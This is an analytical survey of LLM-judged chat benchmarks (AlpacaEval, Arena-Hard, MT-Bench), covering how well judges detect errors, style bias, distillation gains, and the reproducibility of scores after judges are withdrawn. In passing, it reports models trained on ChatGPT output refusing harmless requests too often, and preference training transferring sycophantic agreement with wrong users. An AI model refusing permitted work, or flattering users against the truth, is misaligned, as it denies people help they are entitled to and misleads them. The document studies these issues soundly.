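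Across all twelve datasets, the AlpacaEval ranking has a Spearman correlation of about −0.14 with MMLU, 0.17 with GSM8K and 0.27 with BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. With only twelve datasets, none of these differs clearly from zero. The correlation with coding is much higher, at 0.85. Judged scores can therefore track an ability, perhaps because a model trained on very short answers doesn't learn to write essays or programs.

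AlpacaEval conflicts most clearly with other evaluations in how it ranks two models. The 7B Tülu model, trained partly on GPT output, scored 48.6% on AlpacaEval, while a 65B model trained only on human-written data scored 43.4%. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 25% and the larger one 60%. Expert annotators also favoured the larger model when they judged only whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it met the request without significant errors or repetition.

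Wang and colleagues disagreed with part of the "false promise" verdict. In their tests, ShareGPT data raised LLaMA's scores on knowledge, maths and coding, and they concluded that imitation can bring large gains if the data cover enough skills. The MMLU results may differ because Gudibande and colleagues showed the model five solved examples before each question, while Wang and colleagues showed none. Solved examples already bring out much of what a base model knows, which leaves less for fine-tuning to add.

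### What a manner is worth to users

A better style can be a real improvement because it makes correct answers easier to use. When LLaMA-13B answered a question about the Federal Reserve by repeating one phrase three times, its knowledge was of little use. Gudibande and colleagues themselves recommend imitation to teams that have a strong base model and want to avoid paying for human-written training data. But a confident layout also makes wrong answers harder to spot.

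Models trained to imitate ChatGPT also learned its caution. On ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces hateful text when prompted to, LLaMA 13B did so 82.6% of the time before training on ShareGPT and 2.5% after, compared with 27.7% for ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suspect that the imitating models had learned to refuse too often, in which case part of the drop came from a tendency to refuse harmless requests as well.

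This benefit depends on the teacher. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), students of a reasoning model gave toxic replies to 20.3% of benign prompts, close to the 17.7% for ordinary instruction-tuned models, but produced stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%).

### Students of reasoning models

The 2023 conclusion that imitation barely raises ability no longer holds now that there are reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Training a smaller model on their output, usually called distillation, has produced large gains on tests with answer keys.

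In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Microsoft's 14B Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million prompts with reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Accuracy rose by more than 50 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The competition took place after the team had finalized its training data, so leaked questions cannot explain the gain. Scores also rose by 30 to 60 points on planning and scheduling problems that the training had not targeted. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) reports that distillation alone raised a much smaller model's score on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 43.3%.

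It is harder to tell whether such training teaches a model new abilities or elicits ones it already has. Kim and colleagues took a 1.5B maths model and kept only the training problems it had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They then trained it on correct solutions to these problems from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Its accuracy on a test of 500 problems rose from 60% to 68%, but the original model caught up when given enough attempts. A version that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 answers from its R1 model did extend what the model could solve. It solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model.

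Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands a model's capability only when it brings new knowledge, and that reasoning patterns alone make a model more accurate on problems already within its reach. The first claim is less secure than the second. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is 21 problems against 17. DeepSeek's student had also seen more than 25 times as many examples, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of new knowledge from that of more training.

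### When ability transfers

Imitation training improves an ability only if the training data exercises it. *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) compares six models, each made by training the Llama-3.1-8B base model on a different teacher model's answers to everyday chat prompts. The six trained models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ranged from 13.4% to 41.0%. Their scores stayed between 29% and 33% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and between 28% and 31% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

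Qwen2.5-72B was the best teacher for AlpacaEval, and Command R+, a larger model, was the worst. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B get almost the same AlpacaEval score themselves, but their students scored 41.0% and 24.9% respectively. The students closely copied their teachers' use of bold text, headings and lists. Feuer and Hegde conclude that a student picks up clarity, completeness and tone from ordinary chat data, but gains knowledge and mathematical ability only from data chosen to teach them.

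Improving a model's ability also takes more examples than changing its style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that 100 maths examples were enough to remove most of Llama 3's formatting errors, while its reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew to the full 7,500.

A teacher that shows its reasoning seems to help more than one of the same size that doesn't. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares two 8B teachers, each used to train a student with under a billion parameters to write summaries. The reasoning teacher's student beat the untrained model by 18.7 points on a checklist, while the other student beat it by only 0.6, which was not statistically significant. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) used the same prompts for all three reasoning teachers it tested and reports that the strongest teacher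 produced the best student.

But the student has to be able to follow the teacher's solutions. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) argues that a solution needs to be more than correct to be useful for training, and tests whether a student can finish it when given the first part. Abdin and colleagues handled this by choosing prompts at the edge of what Phi-4 could already do. The full reasoning of many leading models is also hidden, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) points out, so nobody else can train on it.

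### Where chat scores miss the difference

When two models differ greatly in ability, their judged scores can still be about the same or rank the weaker one higher. The first row below compares two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on 1,000 general chat examples and the other on 1,000 maths problems. The other rows use figures from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

| Models compared | Judged result | Answer-keyed result |
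|---|---|---|
| Chat-trained and maths-trained Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o prefers the first on 84.4% of maths problems, the second on 0.24% | GSM8K: 14.7% and 46.5% |
| Llama-70B distilled from R1, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Arena-Hard: 60.6 and 81.2 | AIME 2024: 70.0% and 18.9% |
| Qwen3-235B with and without reasoning | Arena-Hard: 95.6 and 96.1 | AIME 2024: 85.7% and 40.1% |

The first result is the most damaging because the judge was comparing answers to the same maths problems that one model solved three times as often. On questions that require combining several facts, however, the same judge preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%. Raghavendra and colleagues used a general judging prompt, but MT-Bench's reference answers should prevent some of these mistakes.

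The second comparison uses different base models, so it can't isolate the effect of distillation. The third uses one model in two modes, but both scores are so close to 100 that Arena-Hard had little room to show a difference. Most chat prompts also don't require competition mathematics, so a judge could be right to rate the two modes equally on them.

The size of a judged gain is also a poor guide to ability. Abdin and colleagues' model with additional reinforcement learning gained 10 points on Arena-Hard and 50 on AIME, whereas changing the chat teacher in Feuer and Hegde's study changed AlpacaEval scores by almost 28 points and left knowledge scores nearly unchanged. The 19-point gain on Arena-Hard from training on Chatbot Arena data is just as hard to interpret.

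A team that claims its recipe makes a model more capable therefore needs to test that capability with an answer key and enough questions for a reliable result. Abdin and colleagues found that AIME scores averaged over five runs could still differ by 5 to 10 points between sets of runs.

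## What the judges overlook: factual errors, safety and flattery

A recipe can also raise its judged score while its model makes more factual errors, gives unsafe advice or agrees with users who are wrong. The judge may fail to detect these faults, or detect them but still rate the answer higher for other reasons. The benchmark may also have no prompts that expose them. A stronger judge or a reference answer can improve detection, and new instructions can change how much an error counts, but only different prompts can expose faults that the current ones don't.

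### Telling a right answer from a wrong one

In Zheng and colleagues' maths test, giving GPT-4 a reference solution cut its wrong verdicts from 14 of 20 to 3. The solution added information without changing the judge's priorities, so most of the 14 errors probably occurred because GPT-4 failed to detect mistakes in the answers.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested detection on a larger scale in *JudgeBench*. They collected hard questions with known answers and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept only the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge could not easily choose between them by tone or formatting. The 350 pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), maths (56) and programming (42). Each judge saw every pair in both orders and was marked correct if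 it picked the right answer both times, or picked it once and called a tie the other time.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with Arena-Hard's. The first result is better than random guessing, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better, because a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. If each verdict counted separately, GPT-4o's 50.9% would be between 51% and 75%, depending on how many of its failures came from changing its verdict when the order changed.

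GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage, because the pairs came from questions that were difficult for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on a second set made from its own answers. GPT-4o did no better on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own, perhaps because Claude's wrong answers were harder to spot.

The models judged answers about as accurately as they answered the questions themselves, where GPT-4o got 54.6% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.6%. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the programming problems but judged only 59.5% of the pairs correctly, while in maths it solved 58.9% and judged 75.0% correctly. A judge is therefore likely to miss more errors as the models it tests approach its own ability.

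Later judges do much better. The table combines results from Tan and colleagues, Subramanian (2026) in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, and Nandakishore (2026) in *CLM-as-a-Judge*. The two columns use different scoring rules, so they are not directly comparable.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Each verdict counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 50.9% | – |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard's prompt | 56.6% | – |
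| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% | – |
| Qwen3-32B, short replies | – | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | – | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | – | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | – | 94.7% |

The best judges of 2026 detect nearly all the errors in JudgeBench, but the cheaper judges that research groups often use still miss many. In Nandakishore's tests, Qwen3-32B was only 74.5% accurate at recognising made-up content, where always giving the same answer would score 58.1%. Reasoning seems to matter more than size. Subramanian found that letting the small model Qwen3.5-4B reason before judging raised its JudgeBench score from 65.6% to 84.0%, about the level of GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

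A judge can match human preferences about as well as a stronger judge and still miss many more errors. Haiku 5.5 matched MT-Bench's human votes 82.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 without reasoning matched them 83.1% of the time, but their JudgeBench scores are 14 points apart.

Reference answers remain an effective remedy. Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. With one short reference answer per question, written by GPT-5.6, 11 scored between 90.3% and 93.4%. The model that scored lowest without a reference rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. Chat benchmarks use fixed prompts, so their makers could store one reference for each prompt that has a correct answer and reuse it for every tested model. But references don't always help. In *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judges on models' use of software tools, showing judges the correct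 result lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9 points, possibly because they relied on it too rigidly.

### What an error costs compared with a change of tone

A judge that detects an error must still decide how much it matters. Tan and colleagues propose a strict order of priority, with following the instructions first, correctness second and style last. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is better than "1+1=2" because it is at least an attempt to answer the question. But any correct answer to the question should beat "Barcelona", however well the wrong answer is written.

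Feuer and colleagues tested whether judges follow such priorities. Using their modified Arena-Hard prompt, with its separate verdicts on five criteria, they calculated how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
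| Conciseness | 0.114 |

They conclude that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. But the correlation for correctness is also high, and these correlations can't show which criterion decided the verdict. The judge gives all its verdicts in one reply, so a general impression may influence them all. A further analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments found that correctness, completeness and style were about equally related to a single common factor.

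The judge's style verdict may not reflect the prompt's definition of style, which is varied, conversational writing without needless lists or generic introductions. Feuer and colleagues describe one 8B model's answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, yet that model outscored GPT-4. If the judge had applied the definition, the model should have done badly on style.

Their second experiment is more informative because it changes the answers themselves. In one version, they changed one important fact in each answer from their top-scoring model, a Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. In others, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the whole answer to be repetitive, as short as possible or sarcastic, without changing its factual claims. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge. The last column applies each loss to a hypothetical starting score of 40.

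| Change to every answer | Loss of score | A score of 40 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% | 36.8 |
| One fact made wrong | 13% | 34.8 |
| As short as possible | 63% | 14.8 |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% | 1.6 |

The changes differ greatly in size. In one example, the wrong version of a long answer about building a chatbot differs from the original only in advising the user not to make the data consistent. The sarcastic version mocks the user throughout, and many people would rather have a polite answer with one bad tip. The short version also leaves out explanations, so part of its penalty is for missing content. Bland wording is purely a fault of style, and the judge penalized it less than the factual error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the judge is lenient about single errors than that it generally puts style first.

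The 13% loss also leaves open why the judge was lenient. Suppose it notices a share d of the errors, and a noticed error turns a win into a loss with probability w. If the score is a simple win rate, it falls by

relative loss = d × w

We would expect a loss of 13% from a judge that detects every error but penalizes only 13% of them, or from one that detects only 13% of the errors and penalizes all of those. Asking the judge directly whether each altered answer is correct would help distinguish between the two explanations, but the published results include only the overall loss.

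Under either explanation, a large difference in error rates can have little effect on a comparison of recipes. Suppose two models would each score 40 without errors, and recipe A's model makes an error of this kind in 30% of its answers while recipe B's does so in 10%. If each error lowers an answer's score by 13%, A scores 38.4 and B 39.5. A's model makes these errors three times as often, but the difference of about one point is far below the roughly four points needed for significance on Arena-Hard, and a slightly more pleasant style could put A ahead.

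Newer judges still show some of this weakness. RM-Bench tests judges on pairs of better and worse answers that vary in style. Subramanian reports that GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate. The decision models' accuracy dropped by 12.9 to 33.1 points.

### SOS-Bench and the results by training method

If judges overlook errors, judged scores should differ from the results of tests with answer keys. Feuer and colleagues first compared how four leaderboards scored eight leading models. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, Stanford's collection of tests. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other.

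Eight models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. Chatbot Arena's human votes also correlated only moderately with LiveBench (0.65) and HELM (0.68). Part of the gap therefore comes from the difference between what people prefer and what answer keys measure, and replacing the LLM judge with human voters would not remove that part.

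To measure the difference across training methods, the team built SOS-Bench, short for "Substance Outweighs Style". It combines 19 existing tests, totaling 152,380 questions, and groups them into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. These groups stand for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, three widely used goals for AI assistants. The next table starts with a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on the dialogue dataset UltraChat and adds one preference method at a time.

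| Preference method | Instruction following | World knowledge | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 23.2 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| ORPO | 42.9 | 23.6 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 42.4 | 22.1 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| R-DPO | 39.6 | 21.7 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 39.4 | 21.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 38.6 | 21.3 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

Every method more than doubled the Arena-Hard score, while the other scores changed by less than three points, except that safety fell 4.8 points with ORPO. IPO has the highest judged score but the lowest scores for instruction following and knowledge. It also has the highest safety score, so the judged and safety rankings agree on the top method.

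Across the five methods, the Arena-Hard and world-knowledge rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.9. With so few methods, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The 2.3-point gap in world knowledge between ORPO and IPO is larger than the sampling error of about half a point, but that error does not include variation between training runs. Instruction following has only 740 questions and an error of about 3.5 points, so most of the differences in that column could be noise.

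Tests of DPO on other starting models suggest that it can raise judged scores without weakening safety. On a model trained with Magpie data, DPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8 and safety from 43.9 to 48.9, while knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. On the Tülu 2 data mix, Arena-Hard rose from 4.3 to 12.4, safety barely changed and knowledge fell by one point. The UltraChat result is unclear because two tables in the paper give different safety scores for the DPO model: 46.8, which is below the starting model's score, and 48.5, which is above it. The tables also give different Arena-Hard scores for the starting model.

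These results support the warning that a large gain in judges' scores can accompany a small loss of knowledge, but not the abstract's more general claim that judges' preferences do not correlate with safety, knowledge or instruction following.

SOS-Bench's definitions are also open to dispute. Feuer and colleagues justify using knowledge to measure honesty by arguing that a model needs knowledge to give true answers. But a model with that knowledge can still tell users what they want to hear, and a model without it can admit that it lacks the answer. The knowledge group also includes competition maths, programming and logic problems, which measure ability more than truthfulness.

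BBQ, a test of social bias, supplies 45% of the questions in the safety score. The published margins of error are what one would expect if every question counted equally, so BBQ probably dominates the average and could hide a change in how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Another test, WMDP, covers hazardous knowledge and gives credit for wrong answers, which makes a less knowledgeable model look safer.

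### Prompts that seldom call for a refusal

When Feuer and colleagues asked for a separate safety verdict on Arena-Hard, most models got nearly the same score. In GPT-4o's judgments, safety was almost unrelated to the other four criteria. One would expect both results if nearly all the prompts are harmless. When a user asks for a program that counts faces in a video, both answers are normally safe, so the judge has nothing to penalise.

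None of MT-Bench's eight categories is about safety, and none of the seven qualities used to select Arena-Hard's prompts favours requests that a model should refuse. The judging instructions omit safety too; Arena-Hard's tell the judge to look for mistakes but don't mention harm. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their paper "largely neglects safety" and expect that a modified judging prompt could address this, but a new judging prompt would achieve little without new test prompts. A recipe that stopped a model from refusing dangerous requests could therefore leave its scores on these benchmarks almost unchanged. AlpacaEval comes with a warning that it does not measure risks.

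Chat benchmarks leave out other useful behaviour too. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two coders read the documentation of eleven benchmarks, including MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and rate what each one scores. None of them scores whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by citing sources or admitting uncertainty.

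Citing sources can even lower a score. When Feuer and colleagues added references to a model's answers, its Arena-Hard score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary. The references were not always relevant, so the lower score may have been fair, but the result does show that an appearance of authority doesn't automatically raise a score.

The coders also gave Arena-Hard no credit for testing how models handle unclear requests, although its judging prompt instructs the judge to prefer a request for clarification to an answer based on assumptions. This instruction probably has little effect, because Arena-Hard's prompts were selected to favour specific requests.

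If a benchmark added dangerous requests, its judges might not score the answers reliably. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that frontier judges largely lost their accuracy advantage over open ones on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about safety. A panel of frontier judges would help less than its size suggests, because the six in the study shared so many errors that they were worth about two independent judges. Some of the apparent errors may reflect disputed labels, since people disagree about which of two answers is safer.

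### Agreement with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. There is less evidence on how judges treat sycophancy than on how they treat factual errors, and most of it is indirect. A direct test would use prompts in which the user states something false, each paired with two answers of similar length and tone, one that corrects the user and one that agrees. Comparing how often the judge and people choose the agreeing answer would show whether the judge favors sycophancy more than people do.

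Human voters seem to favour agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) had three language models grade pairs from Chatbot Arena and from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences. In every dataset, all three rated the preferred answers as more agreeable than the rejected ones. This is not evidence of sycophancy, since an agreeable answer may simply be polite, or the user may be right. The graders also agreed only moderately on which answers were inappropriately agreeable, with kappas between 0.39 and 0.52. But if voters do reward sycophancy, a judge that matched them perfectly would reward it too, and the problem would not show up in its correlation with Chatbot Arena.

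*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user raised it in a follow-up message than when they evaluated both positions side by side. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use side-by-side comparison, so their judges may resist a mistaken claim that would sway the same model in conversation. It also found that detailed reasoning made a user's rebuttal more persuasive, even when its conclusion was wrong. A long, well-argued answer that supports a user's mistake might persuade a judge in the same way, but the paper's abstract covers user rebuttals, not competing chat answers.

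There is little evidence on whether higher chat scores come with more sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training can transfer sycophancy through data that look neutral. A team could therefore remove every flattering example from its preference pairs and still train a sycophantic model. This finding does not show that recipes with higher judged scores produce more sycophantic models.

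An older result, however, shows that judged quality and truthfulness can improve together. In Zheng and colleagues' study, training LLaMA-7B on roughly 3,000 conversations raised its MT-Bench score and also raised its TruthfulQA score from 0.22 to 0.32. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but not whether it gives in when a user insists on a mistake.

The study of neutral data also describes a method that researchers could apply to chat benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 read each prompt in an open preference dataset, with both answers in random order, and recorded whether the user took a position, whether that position was true, false or impossible to verify, and how far each answer agreed with it. Running the same check on two recipes' answers to AlpacaEval's prompts would show how often the users in those prompts are wrong and which recipe's model agrees with them more.

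## Whether a score can be reproduced after the judge model is changed or withdrawn

A judge's strengths and biases are specific to one version of a model, and companies often replace their models. On 26 March 2026, OpenAI shut down the version of GPT-4 Turbo used as the judge in both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1. Papers still cite its scores, but researchers can no longer use it to score new recipes through OpenAI's ordinary interface.

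### Same verdicts, same number or same ranking

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO. Reproducing this result could mean getting the same verdicts from the same judge on the same answers, getting roughly the same two win rates from a substitute judge, or finding only that SimPO still beats DPO.

The claim that SimPO is the better recipe requires only that SimPO still rank higher, by a margin larger than the noise. Repeating the verdicts can catch mistakes in the original run. A team needs matching numbers if it wants to print its own method's score beside the published 44.7% without rerunning SimPO.

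Identical grades were hard to get even while the judge model was available. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) took the median of three GPT-4o grades for each MT-Bench answer because the grades varied even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word. A model's name may also be an alias, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers may point it to a new version without notice.

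One way to detect such changes is to have the judge rescore a few fixed texts at intervals. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, did this with 12 essays. Partway through the study, a provider reclassified one judge, Sonnet 4, as a legacy model, and the judge refused all 12 essays.

### What OpenAI has shut down

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the dates for most of the models that the chat benchmarks use:

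| Model | Role | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Baseline of AlpacaEval 1 | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314 | Baseline of Arena-Hard v0.1 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) | Judge and baseline of AlpacaEval 2, judge of Arena-Hard v0.1 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | The version behind "gpt-4", MT-Bench's default judge | 23 October 2026 |
| o3-mini | Baseline for the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 | 23 October 2026 |
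| GPT-4.1 | Default judge of Arena-Hard v2.0 | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI has published two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview. Its notice of 22 April 2026 gives 23 October, but its list of past shutdowns records that access ended on 26 March. A user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* replied that the model was already gone, and later interpreted the October date as applying to its fine-tuned versions. The same notice is the source of the October date for gpt-4-0613 and o3-mini, and neither model appears in the November list of upcoming shutdowns.

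The official page also confirms that OpenAI will withdraw GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, on 14 October 2026, although it promises at least six months for generally available models. Until the withdrawal, a team can still run Arena-Hard v2.0 with GPT-4.1, its default judge.

OpenAI's suggested replacements for gpt-4-1106-preview, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, will also be withdrawn. GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 a month later, so a team that switched to either in March would have to change judges again within ten months. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but a university group is unlikely to pay for that just to check an old score.

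### What remains usable

Losing a baseline model does little harm, because the benchmarks store its answers. A judge can still compare a new model's answers with those text-davinci-003 generated in 2023. But the stored answers cover only the original prompts, so a researcher who adds prompts, or adds a word limit to the existing ones, needs a new baseline.

With stored verdicts, a researcher can also recalculate an old score, run a paired test between two old models or try a new length correction. Stored verdicts don't help to place a new model on the old scale. Researchers can also no longer test the original judge on altered answers, for instance to see how padding or a planted factual error would affect its verdicts.

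AlpacaEval's length control makes the judge harder to replace because it uses a difficulty value for each prompt that is estimated from the original judge's preferences. A team with a new judge must either re-judge many models to estimate new values or reuse the original judge's values.

The most valuable thing for a team to publish is the full set of answers from both recipes, because any future judge can compare them even if the original judge has been changed or withdrawn.

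### How far scores move between versions

GPT-4 Turbo grades more strictly than GPT-4. In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), one model's MT-Bench score fell from 3.36 to 2.48 when GPT-4 Turbo graded the same answers. *HelpSteer2* (2024) found that ten models scored an average of 0.8 points lower with a January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge than with gpt-4-0613.

The stricter judge was probably also the better one. In the HelpSteer2 comparison, its scores correlated more strongly with Chatbot Arena ratings (R² of 0.819, against 0.703), and 13 of the 30 older reference answers were wrong. Changing the judge can improve a benchmark and still make its new scores incomparable with the old ones.

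Meng and colleagues provide the best data on recipes, because they had both judges grade all forty of their models on MT-Bench. GPT-4 Turbo scored every model lower, by 1.3 marks on average. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 1.7 marks, whereas a uniform drop would have kept the ranking the same.

| Starting model | GPT-4: DPO and SimPO | GPT-4: highest score | GPT-4 Turbo: DPO and SimPO | GPT-4 Turbo: highest score |
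|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 7.3 and 7.3 | SLiC-HF and R-DPO, 7.4 | 5.9 and 6.0 | SimPO, 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7.6 and 7.6 | SLiC-HF and IPO, 7.8 | 6.3 and 6.6 | SimPO, 6.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 7.7 and 7.7 | KTO, 7.8 | 6.5 and 6.6 | SimPO and R-DPO, 6.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.0 and 8.0 | IPO, 8.3 | 7.0 and 7.0 | Five methods, 7.0 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO ties with DPO on all four starting models and never has the highest score. With GPT-4 Turbo, it has or shares the highest score on all four. All these gaps are smaller than the 0.44 marks needed for significance in a paired comparison on MT-Bench, so chance could explain the change of winner. Still, if a paper had reported only one judge, SimPO's ranking would have depended on which judge it was.

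### How a table with two judges reverses an order

The larger danger is a table that takes some scores from an older paper and adds new ones from another judge. These are the scores for the Mistral base model:

| | Judge: GPT-4 | Judge: GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| After SimPO | 7.3 | 6.0 |

Suppose a team copies the starting model's 6.3 from a paper that used GPT-4, then has GPT-4 Turbo grade its own SimPO model. Its table shows 6.3 before training and 6.0 after, so SimPO appears to have made the model worse. Yet each judge on its own puts the SimPO model at least a full mark ahead. The apparent change is the sum of two parts:

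apparent change = (gain under the new judge) + (new judge's score for the starting model − old judge's score for it)

In this example, the difference in scores is (6.0 − 4.8) + (4.8 − 6.3) = 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. The −1.5 comes from the change of judge, not the recipe, and would be zero if the same judge graded both models.

Readers comparing papers can mistakenly treat scores from different judges as equivalent, because a benchmark keeps its name when researchers change the judge. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) replaced Arena-Hard's default judge with GPT-4o, which cost less and which the paper describes as more reliable. The paper on minimum Bayes risk used GPT-4o as the judge for AlpacaEval 2. Both papers disclose the change, but readers won't see it in a later table that lists only "Arena-Hard" or "AlpacaEval 2".

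### Converting old scores to a new judge's scale

A team might try to correct for the change by subtracting 1.3 marks from every GPT-4 score. On Meng and colleagues' forty models, this leaves a typical error of about 0.2 marks, which is as large as many of the gaps between recipes.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, explain when old scores can be converted to a new judge's scale. If the new judge is stricter or more lenient with everything, a formula can do this. If it weighs qualities differently, the order of some pairs reverses, and no formula based on the old scores alone can recover the new order. If it gives nearly everything the same score, conversion would erase most of the differences between the old scores.

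In one test, older and newer versions of three open judges scored the same research proposals. A pipeline that selects the highest-scoring 30% would have chosen a partly different set after each update. Some selections also change when the same version scores the proposals twice, so the last column gives only the additional change after an update.

| Update | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Increase over same-version turnover |
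|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not significant | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's average score barely changed, but the new version was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. It did not do this on code reviews, so a judge that works on one kind of text may need to be checked again on another. Among closed models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. A newer version is therefore not predictably stricter or more lenient.

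These results concern single proposals, whereas a chat benchmark averages hundreds of verdicts per model. If a new judge's verdicts differ from the old judge's at random, most of the differences cancel out. They affect a comparison of recipes when they depend on something that varies between the recipes' answers, such as length or formatting.

Equal accuracy does not show that two judges are interchangeable, because they can make their mistakes on different answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no significant change in accuracy across successive releases of the MiniMax model on four sets of labelled judgments, but those releases could still disagree on individual answers. A team that needs to change judges should have the new one re-judge stored answers from models that the old one scored, then compare the models' ranking as well as the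 average score.

Having the judge compare answers instead of grading them protects scores against a change in how strict the judge is, but less well against a change in which kinds of answers it prefers. Even judges from the same period ranked models quite differently on Arena-Hard, which uses comparisons.

### JudgeArena

Lushtaku and colleagues built JudgeArena partly to deal with withdrawn judges. Most benchmarks come with their own software, written around one company's model. JudgeArena runs AlpacaEval, both versions of Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and a translated Arena-Hard in 23 languages through a single command, and lets the user choose the judge. This can be an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run on local hardware, or it can be a hosted model. JudgeArena also includes stored baseline answers and saves the settings with each result.

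In a JudgeArena demonstration with Gemma-4-31B as the judge, Qwen3.5-9B won 78% of its AlpacaEval comparisons against the stored answers of gpt-4-1106-preview. The Gemma-2-9B model trained with SimPO has a published raw win rate of 65.9% against the same answers. These figures do not show that the Qwen model is better, because JudgeArena uses a different judge and judging prompt. Lushtaku and colleagues state that its scores are not directly comparable with the published leaderboards.

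They also expect scores to change between versions of JudgeArena itself. A team that wants to compare methods must therefore run all of them with the same version rather than copy numbers from an older table. This costs more than quoting a leaderboard, but with a judge that costs $0.25 per thousand judgments, judging forty models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts costs only about $8.

### Open judges and closed judges

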